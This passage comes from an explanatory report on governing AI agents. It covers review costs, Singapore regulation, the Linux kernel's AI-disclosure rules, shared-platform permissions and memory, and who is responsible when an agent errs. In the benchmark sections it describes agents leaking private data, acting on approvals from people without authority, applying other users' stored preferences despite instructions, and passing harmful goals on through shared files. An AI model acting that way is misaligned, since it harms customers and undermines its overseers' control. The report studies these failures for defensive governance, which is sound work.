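where $m$ is the cost of running the agent, $q$ the share of cases that people review, and $w$ the cost of one review. The organisation sets a reliability target, finds the cheapest review policy that meets it on one set of cases, and then tests that policy on cases it has not used before.

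They applied the method to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. Each system gave a confidence level with its answer, and the policy sent answers below a chosen level to a clinician. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But to qualify for a target of 76%, Sonnet 5 needed clinicians to review 29.6% of cases, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, about a third more. If a review cost $20, the difference would be $1.92 per case. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

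These figures do not include a measurement of human reviewers. No clinicians reviewed the cases for the study, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the review would give the right result 90% of the time. Using their figures, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability breaks down as

$$0.704 \times 0.838 + 0.296 \times 0.90 = 0.856,$$

where the first product covers the answers that the policy accepts without review and the second covers the reviewed ones. The 0.838 comes from the test, while the 0.90 is the assumption. It may be generous, because the policy deliberately sends people the cases where the agent is least sure, and those may be hard for clinicians too.

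The paper calculates how good the reviewers would have to be for each policy to qualify. They would have to succeed in at least about 68% of cases for Sonnet 5's policy and about 80% for GPT-5.4's. Before relying on a policy, a hospital should test its clinicians on a sample of the referred cases with known answers. A check halfway through a task is harder to evaluate, because the agent's later steps depend on what the reviewer says. The hospital would have to rerun the agent under each policy it wanted to compare.

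Unlike the simple rule, READY also has an optional limit on severe failures. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million has an expected cost of $50, the same as the database command, but a company that couldn't survive the loss has good reason to pay more than that to prevent it.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, and tokens at 20% to 25%. The oversight figure is widely repeated, but McKinsey gives no sample or method for it. Variable costs also exclude the infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so the figure doesn't mean that oversight takes three quarters of the whole budget.

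If McKinsey's figures are roughly right, halving human review would cut a bank's variable costs by more than a third, compared with about an eighth at most from halving the price of tokens. Managers who want to save money will look at review first. Under the rule, they would cut review where it costs more than the harm it prevents, which may not be where reviewers spend the most hours.

### Matching the check to reversibility and impact

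Few companies can estimate the probability and severity of harm for every action, so in practice they sort actions into broad groups. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, expects banks and insurers to do this. Its guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all types of AI, and take effect in stages in October 2027 and October 2028. Under them, the extent of an institution's controls should depend on its risk exposure, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

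The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* says that a basic policy, such as a restriction on entering confidential information, is enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meeting notes. Decisions about credit and insurance need stricter scrutiny because they can deny customers a service. Institutions should consider both the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system has.

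In a consultation draft, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) named three dimensions for assessing risk: impact, complexity and reliance. They correspond loosely to parts of the rule. Impact is the size of the harm. Complexity makes errors more likely and harder to catch. The more an institution relies on a system, the less likely an employee is to notice a mistake by chance before it does damage.

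MAS has also explored the timing of checks in Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a July 2026 paper it developed with eight companies, including HSBC and Visa. Under SAFR, a bank checks an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before a payment or trade, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is also aimed at credit approvals. All three are hard to reverse once another party has received the money or acted on the decision. Another reason for automated checks at this point is that agents act too fast for people to intervene, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026).

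SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, points out that it is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

Another Singapore authority, IMDA, which regulates information technology and media, is more explicit about reversibility. In its framework for AI agents, it asks for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions", and for regular audits of the human oversight itself. According to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, IMDA treats continuous review of everything as impractical in an updated version and adds unusual behaviour to the reasons for requiring approval. It also suggests tracking how often people override the agent. Like an approval rate, an override rate on its own reveals little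 about the quality of review.

Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to interrupt a person. Every email is irreversible once the recipient has read it, but most do no harm. Applied to the company in the email case, a sensible division might look like this:

| Action | Possible harm | Can the company undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy an internal note | Small | Yes, from the earlier version | Audit of a sample |
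| Send a reply with data only from the recipient's record | Usually small | No | Automated reviewer before sending |
| Send a reply with data from a second record | Large | No | Automatic block |
| Refund $20 | Small | Sometimes | Automated limit before, audit of totals after |
| Change the account that receives refunds | Large | Rarely, once money has moved | Employee confirms with the customer first |
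| Delete a customer's record | Large | Yes, if the backup works | Automated reviewer before, audit after |

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, proposes similar criteria in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Uncertainty matters because a company rarely knows the probability of harm for a new kind of action. Even after 1,000 harmless database commands, the true rate of harm could still be about 0.3%, which would mean an expected loss of $150 per command, three times the figure in the worked example. It makes sense to check a new kind of action strictly at first and relax the check as evidence accumulates.

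A company can also make an action more reversible, for example by holding emails for ten minutes before they leave or moving deleted records to a folder that it empties after 30 days. Fortune (2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal by researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and other organisations to give transactions by AI agents protections like escrow and insurance. With escrow, a third party holds the money until both sides have met the conditions, which leaves time to catch a mistake. Insurance compensates the victim but doesn't undo harm such as the leak of a medical history. In the database example, if none of the harm was reversible before, making 90% of it reversible would save $36 per command with the same audit. The company should test that the reversal works, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may fail.

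### Harmless steps that add up

One objection is that this approach considers actions one at a time, while an agent can do serious harm through many steps that each look harmless. Suppose the customer-service agent may refund up to $50 without approval, and one refund request in 100 is fraudulent. The expected loss on a $40 refund is 40 cents, so paying 50 cents for an approval isn't worthwhile.

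If the requests are unrelated, that remains true however many there are, because the expected losses and the costs of checking grow in proportion. The calculation fails when the requests are connected, so that if one is fraudulent, they all are. For example, a fraudster who has found the limit might ask for 200 refunds of $40, or $8,000 in all. The company should then apply the rule to the series as a whole. Suppose an employee gets a single prompt after the tenth refund, when $7,600 is still at stake. With the same one-in-100 chance of fraud and the poor catch rate of 13.6%, the prompt saves about $10 on average and costs 50 cents. The employee would probably catch more than 13.6% of such frauds, since ten refunds to one customer look much more suspicious than one.

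A running total works for things a company can count, such as money, deleted files or messages sent, but not for harm that comes from a combination of actions. An agent might tell a caller another customer's street in one reply, her employer in the next and the date of her operation in a third. None of these facts identifies her on its own, but together they might. To stop the third reply, an automated reviewer needs a record of what the first two disclosed, so the company has to keep more history and pay more for each check. Someone also has to have anticipated the combination. Otherwise, the company has to rely on later audits that examine many actions together, which may come too late to undo the harm in the first case.

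If the company keeps a separate total for each agent, a fraudster can spread 200 requests over ten agents and stay below every limit. A total for each customer or bank account would catch this, provided all ten agents report to the same system.

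## Who governs a platform shared by people and AI agents?

Someone needs the authority to make all ten agents in the refund example report to the same system. That authority may be divided or missing on a shared platform, which is a workspace, code repository or knowledge site where several people and agents change the same material.

Suppose the customer-service company gives a team of eight employees one agent in a shared chat channel. The team leader is allowed to open payment histories and a trainee is not, but both instruct the same agent. If the leader tells the agent on Monday to round all amounts to whole dollars for a presentation, the trainee's reply to a customer on Tuesday may contain a rounded bill. Nobody has the whole trace, because the leader and the trainee each have their own conversation with the agent, and a courier company whose agent looked up a delivery for them keeps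 its own log.

Open-source projects were sharing material among strangers long before agents arrived, so they have had more practice than most companies.

### The Linux kernel's rules

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who decide what to accept into their parts of the code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), developers at the 2025 Maintainers Summit agreed that a human must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them.

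Any contributor to the Linux kernel may use AI, but under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The person who submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code, check its licence, sign it and take full responsibility for it. An agent that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state what it could not test, but it must never send anything itself.

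A maintainer then decides whether to accept the patch. Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, she may treat it like any other, ask for more tests, review it later than human work or reject it outright. According to the kernel documentation, the guidelines exist because tools can increase the volume of contributions while reviewers' time is scarce.

The rule on disclosure has changed the most. At first, contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" line that named the model and its version. In July 2026 Jeff Layton, a developer at Red Hat, proposed dropping the line. He argued that not everyone complied, that the tag was free advertising for makers of proprietary models, and that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Laurent Pinchart (2026) quoted Layton's message in a reply on the kernel's mailing list. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer,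 objected in the same thread that the tag was already useful for many patches in his part of the kernel.

The developers tried a compromise in which the tag said only "LLM". Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, mentioned when he circulated that change that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

On 8 October the next summit gave up on the tag. Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the news site LWN found the tag on 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10%. The real share of AI-assisted changes was surely higher, and one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others knew it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash.

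With so few tags, a maintainer could learn almost nothing from a missing one. If AI had helped with half of all changes, about 7,380 of the 16,649 untagged changes, or 44%, would still have been AI-assisted, barely below the 50% she would have assumed without looking. She could learn something from a tag that was present, as Kroah-Hartman had found. But by October he too supported removing the requirement, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

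The tag also gave contributors a reason to hide their use of AI, because a maintainer who knows that AI helped with a patch may review it last. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had argued in January that documentation would never stop people from sending AI-generated junk, since those people don't label it. In October he added that the project should care whether contributors understand their code, whichever tools they use. He is right that understanding is what matters, but it is harder to check than a tag, because a contributor who is asked to explain a patch can get the explanation from a model.

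Pinchart wanted a replacement for the tag, arguing that careless work would be harder to weed out without one. The tag had disappeared from the documentation by early November, but he has a partial replacement in the guidelines, which still encourage contributors to describe their tools, their prompts, the affected parts of the code and their tests. Summit attendees suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches.

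The maintainers gave up the tag mostly because of poor compliance. Three quarters of the talks at a developers' summit dealt with reducing stress from AI, according to the Russian news report *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Neither that attention nor the 10% figure shows whether the tag had saved reviewers time or kept bad code out.

Maintainers may get some of their help with reviewing patches from more AI. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a budget for reviewing patches with Meta's models. The developers run several models on each patch to filter out invented problems. If that filter is poor, maintainers will have to check the bot's comments as well as the patches.

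### Bans, and a bounty that closed

By contrast, NetBSD, another free operating system, has banned AI-generated code since 2024, and the computer maker System76 bans AI content in COSMIC, its desktop software. Under a ban, honest contributors have nothing to disclose, but AI-generated code is no easier to recognise, so the ban relies on the same honesty as the kernel's tag. According to the Russian report, NetBSD raised $120,000 in donations against a goal of $50,000. That may mean some donors like the ban, but it isn't evidence that contributors obey it or that the code is better.

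According to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026), Mesa, a collection of graphics drivers, lets contributors submit generated code if they understand it. Its developers set this condition after a bad experience. The article also reports that AI-generated junk led cURL, a program for transferring data over networks, to close its bug bounty, which paid outsiders who reported security flaws.

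A bounty can reward people for flooding a project with AI-generated reports, even when few of them describe real flaws. Suppose a project pays $500 for each real flaw, 1% of AI-generated reports describe one, and a report takes a minute to generate and an hour to check. The sender earns an average of $5 a minute, so he has good reason to send hundreds. Maintainers spend an average of 100 hours checking these reports for each real flaw they find. Closing the bounty would remove the sender's reward, but also that of careful researchers, whose reports the project wants.

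The kernel's developers instead ask AI-assisted reporters for a demonstration of the bug and a tested fix. They complain in the documentation that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. This makes junk reports harder to produce and good ones more useful. It also doesn't depend on detecting AI, because a maintainer can run the demonstration whoever wrote it.

### One agent for a whole team

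A company can enforce rules on its own agent that the kernel's developers could only request, because an open-source project can't control the software on its contributors' computers.

The agent should have its own identity. If it works through the trainee's account, the log records everything it does under his name, and nobody can later tell his actions from the agent's. The kernel's ban on agents signing patches similarly keeps people and agents separate. If the agent has its own account, the log also has to record who asked, which is easy for a single request but much harder once the agent hands work to others. Nian and colleagues point out that work on authenticated delegation deals with who is permitted to act, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved.

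The company then has to choose whose access the agent uses. If the agent inherits the requester's access, it can open payment histories for the team leader but not for the trainee. If it has fixed access, anyone who can talk to it can potentially use all of that access. The trainee could ask it for a payment history that he is not allowed to open himself. Security engineers call a program exploited this way a confused deputy.

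Inherited access has a gap too. When the leader asks about a payment history in the shared channel, the trainee can read the answer. A stricter rule would let the agent use only the records

$$R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{requester}} \cap R_{\text{readers}},$$

where the symbol $\cap$ keeps only what belongs to every set. The three sets are the records that the agent may use, those that the requester may see, and those that every reader of the answer may see.

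| Person | Contact details | Payment histories | Staff files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Team leader | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trainee | Yes | No | No |

The leader can get contact details and payment histories in a private conversation, but only contact details in the shared channel. The agent never opens staff files, even for her. In a large channel, the information that everyone is allowed to see can shrink to almost nothing, so the agent needs a way to answer privately. The company also has to decide in advance whose access applies to work that runs overnight, when nobody is asking.

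An agent with the correct permissions can still pick the wrong record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested a constructed case much like the misdirected email. Two customers matched, the lookup returned the wrong one first, and agents changed that customer's account and leaked her data. The remedy was a lookup that compared the user's street with the records on the server. When the user was truthful, neither harm could occur, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched. But the lookup would also work for anyone else who knew the street, so a company still has to verify who is asking.

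Administrators can also set limits that individual users can't relax. Many users remove checks when they can, as the settings of Claude Code users showed. A developer who does this on her own computer mostly risks her own files, but on a shared platform she also risks the data of colleagues who had no say. An administrator can likewise expose users to risks they didn't choose by approving an add-on for everybody, including employees who would have refused it. A sensible rule is that users may tighten a central limit but not loosen it.

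### What one user leaves in memory for the next

Even with correct permissions, a shared agent can carry information between people through its memory. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an example with a hospital agent. One user asks for the number of patients last year, explaining that she means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and stores the exchange. Another user later asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year. Although neither user has done anything wrong, the agent applies the first user's meaning and answers 2, when the right answer is 0.

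To test how easily this happens, Yang and colleagues wrote such conventions by hand, including definitions, rounding rules and ways of counting. They paired each one with up to three related tasks that the agent solved correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. They used two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, to test an agent that writes database queries and reuses earlier solutions, and a simulated Slack workspace to test an agent that can read everyone's full message history.

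| Test material | Later tasks that went wrong | After cleaning the memory |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack | 57.4% | 6% |

Before storage, a language model cleaned each exchange by rewriting it to remove personal preferences and local definitions. If it couldn't separate them from the useful content, it stored nothing. This worked well for messages but much less well for the hospital agent, which also stores code. The cleaning model might delete the sentence "round to whole dollars" but leave the rounding command in the stored query, and the agent would then copy that command into its next query.

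Most of the errors produced no warning. In the eICU test without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers, so about 69% of all runs ended with an incorrect number that looked fine.

Yang and colleagues chose both conventions that could cause errors and later tasks that resembled them, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary office would have this problem. They also used GPT-4o, now an old model. A newer model might notice more often that a definition belongs to somebody else, but there is evidence that telling an agent so isn't enough. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), researchers reserved seven of the agent's ten preference entries for the current user, labelled the source of each entry, and instructed the agent not to apply other people's preferences. An audit of failed outputs still found agents applying them.

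Private information can move the same way. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) labelled each piece of information in their test by whether the task needed it and which users were allowed to have it. Better system design reduced leaks, but even leading models did not reliably filter out inappropriate content or restrict information to authorised users.

These results support enforcing the boundary in the software that retrieves memories, because an agent can't misapply an entry it never receives. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how researchers traced leaks between users to a pooled search that returned other people's entries. Switching memory off may not prevent all sharing. In another experiment the survey covers, researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory, but some still passed the goals on through shared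 files.

Keeping everyone's entries completely separate would waste much of the benefit of sharing. If the leader discovers that two business accounts have merged, the agent's next answer to any employee should reflect it. Personal preferences could stay with the person, while the team reviews additions to its common memory the way a software project reviews changes to its code. Somebody would have to accept each entry, which would carry a note of who wrote it and which tasks it applies to. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, similar labels and a fresh check before an agent reuses one person's entry for another.

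Few designs for this kind of control exist yet. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that retain information between tasks and found that more of the research concerned storing and retrieving information than governing, repairing or deleting it. The paper recommends specifying what permits each stored item to influence an action and which users, tasks and times the item covers. With those limits, the instruction to round to whole dollars would have expired after the presentation.

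### When everyone brings an agent

In other workspaces, each person has their own agent, and the agents negotiate. No single administrator controls all the agents, and each can access only its owner's files. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement with 124 tasks in six areas. In a software task, for example, one owner's agent writes the code, another's reviews it, a third acts for the owner of that part of the code, and a fourth supplies the test results.

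Each task comes in five versions, for a total of 620 scenarios. One version has no attacker. The other four add hostile messages, files or database entries meant to disrupt the cooperation, corrupt tools or evidence, leak private information, or get an action approved by someone without the authority to approve it. The planted material can't cause harm by itself. An attack counts as successful only if an agent acts on the material or passes it on, and if a language model that judges the records afterwards finds both the harm and a clear link to the attack.

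| Area | Best of eight models | Worst of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 83.0% | 11.0% |
| Bargaining | 68.3% | 11.7% |
| Public bidding | 55.0% | 1.7% |
| Clinical coordination | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| Trading | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Software changes | 34.0% | 1.6% |

Each percentage is the share of scenarios in which the agents completed the task. Four in five scenarios included an attack, so a low score can mean the work was hard, the attack disrupted it, or both. In trading, one of the smallest models tied for first place, so that column doesn't separate strong models from weak ones very well. The strongest model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, has since had several successors.

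Task completion is poor evidence that nothing went wrong, because a buyer's agent can close a purchase and still reveal the buyer's maximum budget. Wang and colleagues therefore scored harm separately from task completion. Attacks on authority and attacks on tools or evidence succeeded most often, while attempts to disrupt cooperation succeeded least. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted attacks best overall, but no model was best against every kind.

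The high rate for attacks on authority matters most for governance. An agent may receive a clear approval from a person who had no right to give it, or an approval that covered a different stage of the work. To reject it, the agent has to know who owns what in somebody else's workspace, and it often can't look that up. The platform could keep a register of owners and check every approval against it before the action runs, though Wang and colleagues did not test such a register.

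### Audit trails across organisations

Wang and colleagues could link harm to an attack because a single gateway carried and recorded every message and tool call in their test. Separate companies have no shared gateway like this unless someone runs one.

Suppose a customer asks a company to send her parcel to a new address. The company's agent passes the request to the courier's agent, which passes it to a warehouse's agent, and the parcel goes to the wrong house. The request is task 812 in the company's log, job C-77 in the courier's, and order 3054 in the warehouse's, where the clock runs two minutes slow. All three logs may be accurate, but an investigator can't easily show that their entries refer to the same request.

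Researchers and AI developers who met in Singapore in May 2026 produced a principle for such cases. Under it, whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that divides a task among agents and passes work between them, should keep the audit trail coherent across all the agents and organisations involved. In the parcel case, the operator could give the request one number at the start, require every agent to log it, and record each handover, its time and the permission behind it. The investigator can then ask each company for its entries under that number. If the operator recorded a handover to the warehouse but the warehouse has no matching entry, she knows where evidence is missing.

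The operator is responsible for this job because it takes part in every handover, while each company deals only with its neighbours. The operator needs only the number, the times and a reference to each company's own record, not the customer's address.

This gives the operator a lot of power over the evidence, including evidence of its own mistakes. The other companies should keep their own logs, along with fingerprints of the operator's entries, so they can detect later changes. The operator can't force a courier to keep good records unless the contract requires it.

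The principle helps least when the agents have no common operator. If agents contact one another directly, it assigns the job to nobody. Nian and colleagues expect that investigators will then have to reconstruct a web of interactions instead of a single chain. The principle would also have helped little in the Hugging Face intrusion, because no contract or shared task number connected Hugging Face with OpenAI.

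### What to enforce, and what to leave to norms

Central enforcement works best for conditions that software can test, such as which records an agent may open, whose memory it may search and who may approve a change. Relying on a model to follow these rules voluntarily is a mistake, because an instruction in its prompt is only a norm, and agents broke that norm in the experiments on shared preferences.

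Software can't test whether a contributor understands her patch or whether a colleague's definition of "last year" suits today's question. People have to judge these, and a community can only set expectations and respond when someone falls short. The kernel's developers can do this because nothing enters the code until a maintainer accepts it, but they have almost no control over how contributors write their patches. The tag failed where they had no control, because few maintainers asked about AI use and contributors who left the tag out usually faced no consequence.

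On a Wikipedia-style site or in a company document that anyone can edit immediately, people review a change only after it takes effect. Enforcing a norm therefore depends on how quickly someone notices a bad edit and whether the platform can restore the earlier version. When agents can make hundreds of edits an hour, a central limit on their speed would protect the people who have to catch the bad ones.

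Central control also has drawbacks. One wrong setting affects the whole team at once, and an administrator may not know that the trainee needs payment histories on days when he covers for the leader. If the limits make the agent useless, employees may paste customer data into a private chatbot that the company can't monitor. The company can reduce this risk by publishing the limits with the reasons for them and naming someone who can grant exceptions. Pinchart lost his argument over the tag, but he made it on a public mailing list, and the people who set the rule answered him. An employee whose request the agent refuses often can't find out which setting caused the refusal.

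## Who is responsible for work shared with AI?

After the privacy officer finishes her investigation, the company must decide what it owes the customer whose address it disclosed, whether any employee did something wrong, and whether an outside supplier should share the cost. These decisions involve four kinds of responsibility.

Someone causally contributed to the disclosure if it would not have happened, or would have been less likely, had they acted differently. A duty to oversee is a responsibility, assigned in advance, to prevent or catch such failures. Professional accountability means having to explain one's conduct to an employer or professional body that can impose consequences. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or a penalty.

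### Five parties and one email

To separate the roles, suppose one employee asked the agent to answer the customer and a colleague approved the draft. The approval prompt showed him the recipient, the subject line and the first two lines of the draft, and he could not open the rest. The company chose this prompt and gave the agent access to every customer record. It buys the model from one supplier and the shared workspace from another.

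| Party | Causal contribution | Duty to oversee | Professional accountability | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its model put the wrong data in the draft | Test the model and disclose known faults | Little, if its staff tested with reasonable care | Mainly to the company, under their contract |
| Deploying company | It allowed access to every record and chose the short prompt | The main duty, because it designed the process | The manager responsible has to explain the design | To the customer and the data protection authority |
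| Employee who asked | She started the task | Use the agent as trained | Little | Usually none to the customer |
| Reviewer who approved | He could have refused | Check what the prompt let him check | Some, but he couldn't see the address | Usually none to the customer |
| Platform operator | Its software carried the message | Keep access limits and logs working | Little | Mainly to the company, under their contract |

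The agent also contributed to the disclosure, but nobody can discipline it or collect damages from it, so people and organisations have to bear the other kinds of responsibility.

The last column simplifies European law. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the company is the "controller" because it decides why and how it uses customer data. It usually has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authority, and the customer can claim compensation. Suppliers that handle the data for the company also have some duties. Employers generally have to pay for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work.

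Causal contributions don't add up to 100%, because a narrower access limit, a better model or a reviewer who insisted on reading the whole email could each have prevented the disclosure on its own. When a court divides damages into percentages, it is judging how badly each party behaved, which can't be determined from the chain of causes.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Changed fact | What shifts | What stays the same |
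|---|---|---|
| The prompt highlighted the second customer's address, and the reviewer had time to read it | The reviewer has much more to answer for at work | The company is still liable to the customer |
| The reviewer has to approve 400 drafts in an eight-hour shift | Accountability moves to the manager who set the workload | The reviewer could still have refused this draft |
| The employee pasted the stranger's record into her request | She has to explain why | The company's duty to check outgoing data |
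| The provider knew that its model confused customers with the same surname and told nobody | The provider may owe the company damages | The company is still liable to the customer |
| A workspace update removed an access limit that the company had set | The operator failed in its duty and may owe damages | The company should test its limits after updates |
| The same fault had caused a complaint a month earlier | The company's failure is more serious, and a penalty more likely | The reviewer's position, unless someone had warned him |

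A reviewer who has to approve 400 drafts in eight hours has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, he can check at most 240 of them. By setting that workload, the company has decided that at least 160 drafts a day will go out without a proper check, even if its policy requires human approval.

The customer has a claim against the company under every change, because she trusted it with her data and had no say in which model, workspace or reviewer it used. The changes mostly affect how the other parties divide the blame and the cost, which people often do badly.

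### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one important tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The press blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the designers had left out the indicator, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging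 that started the trouble.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer. The technician couldn't have known about the fault, and investigators had worked for months before the accidents became public. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident attracts immediate publicity and the operator seemed able to intervene. The reviewer in the email case is in that position, because the log shows his name beside "approved" but not what the prompt left out.

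In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. The driver, who had been looking down instead of at the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. It was fair to give her some of the blame. Prosecutors never charged Uber, which is harder to defend because the company had removed a layer of protection.

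Elish's cases concern public perceptions of blame, and a few well-chosen accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Experiments give it some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues reported how people assigned blame for invented crashes. When only one driver, human or machine, had erred, people blamed that driver. When both had erred, they put less of the blame on the machine. Both also erred in the email case, where the agent made a mistake and the reviewer missed it.

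A warning from an AI system can also increase the blame on the person who ignores it. In 2025 Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed version, 50% sided with the patient if an AI system had also missed the bleed, compared with about 73% if the system had found it. The added blame is reasonable when the warning is reliable. But if most warnings are false, someone reviewing emails may start blocking harmless ones to protect himself.

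Both experiments used short invented cases about a crash or a scan. They don't establish how people would divide blame when an agent has taken fifty steps and several employees and suppliers were involved.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

A law that requires human oversight can create moral crumple zones on a large scale. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 rely on human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.

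Green first argues that people are bad at the job these policies give them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrode risk assessment software, they often did so to detain people it had recommended for release. Explanations of a system's reasoning can make people trust its wrong answers more.

Green also argues that the promise of a human check allows institutions to adopt systems they should have repaired or rejected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds the ruling contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that must not affect the sentence,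 and if the score does affect it, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the score's errors.

The same arrangement also gives people someone to blame when something goes wrong. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the technology companies blamed the officers. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and disciplined those involved, although he had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. The officers made serious mistakes, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

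The first argument applies less well to some work with AI agents. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody can look up the right answer. But a reviewer who can see both an email and the customer's record can check whether the addresses match. Green also cites child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better-designed tasks could help.

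Even if reviewers caught 90% of bad emails, the company should still answer for its choice of agent, access limits and prompt. Green wants government agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. A private company has no public to ask, but it can provide that evidence by testing before launch whether its reviewers catch planted errors.

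Johann Laux, a researcher at Oxford, says on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface* that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, so their trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. A company can easily tick a box to confirm that it gave the overseer two pages of instructions. Laux would test whether the overseer then acts as intended, though he concedes that this is slow and costly.

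### Matching the duty to the power

The best reply to Elish and Green is to hold people responsible for what they could control. A contributor to the Linux kernel can fairly take full responsibility for a patch, because she can study it for a week or decide not to send it. A reviewer with 72 seconds and two lines of text can't take full responsibility for an email. If the company wants him to take it, the company has to show him the whole draft, give him time to read it and accept that he will sometimes say no.

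Someone also has to be responsible for the process as a whole. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says, "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." An executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, and an employee is responsible for the decision she can make. Daria Hvizdalova of Make, another software company, wants every important AI workflow to have a named owner with the authority to change or suspend it.

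Most of the people ITPro quotes work for technology vendors, which benefit when responsibility rests with the customer's managers. One of them, Jerry Caviston of Archive360, says that the deploying organisation must be accountable for how it uses an agent, though the provider may share responsibility for a defect. This division is fair when the deploying organisation knows about the defect or could have found it, but much less fair when only the provider could have known.

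A named owner can also become a crumple zone, just as the reviewer one level below can. If the customer-service manager needs a director's permission to switch off the agent, the director can blame her for failures she lacked the authority to stop. A practical test is whether she could stop the agent this afternoon without having to defend the lost productivity.

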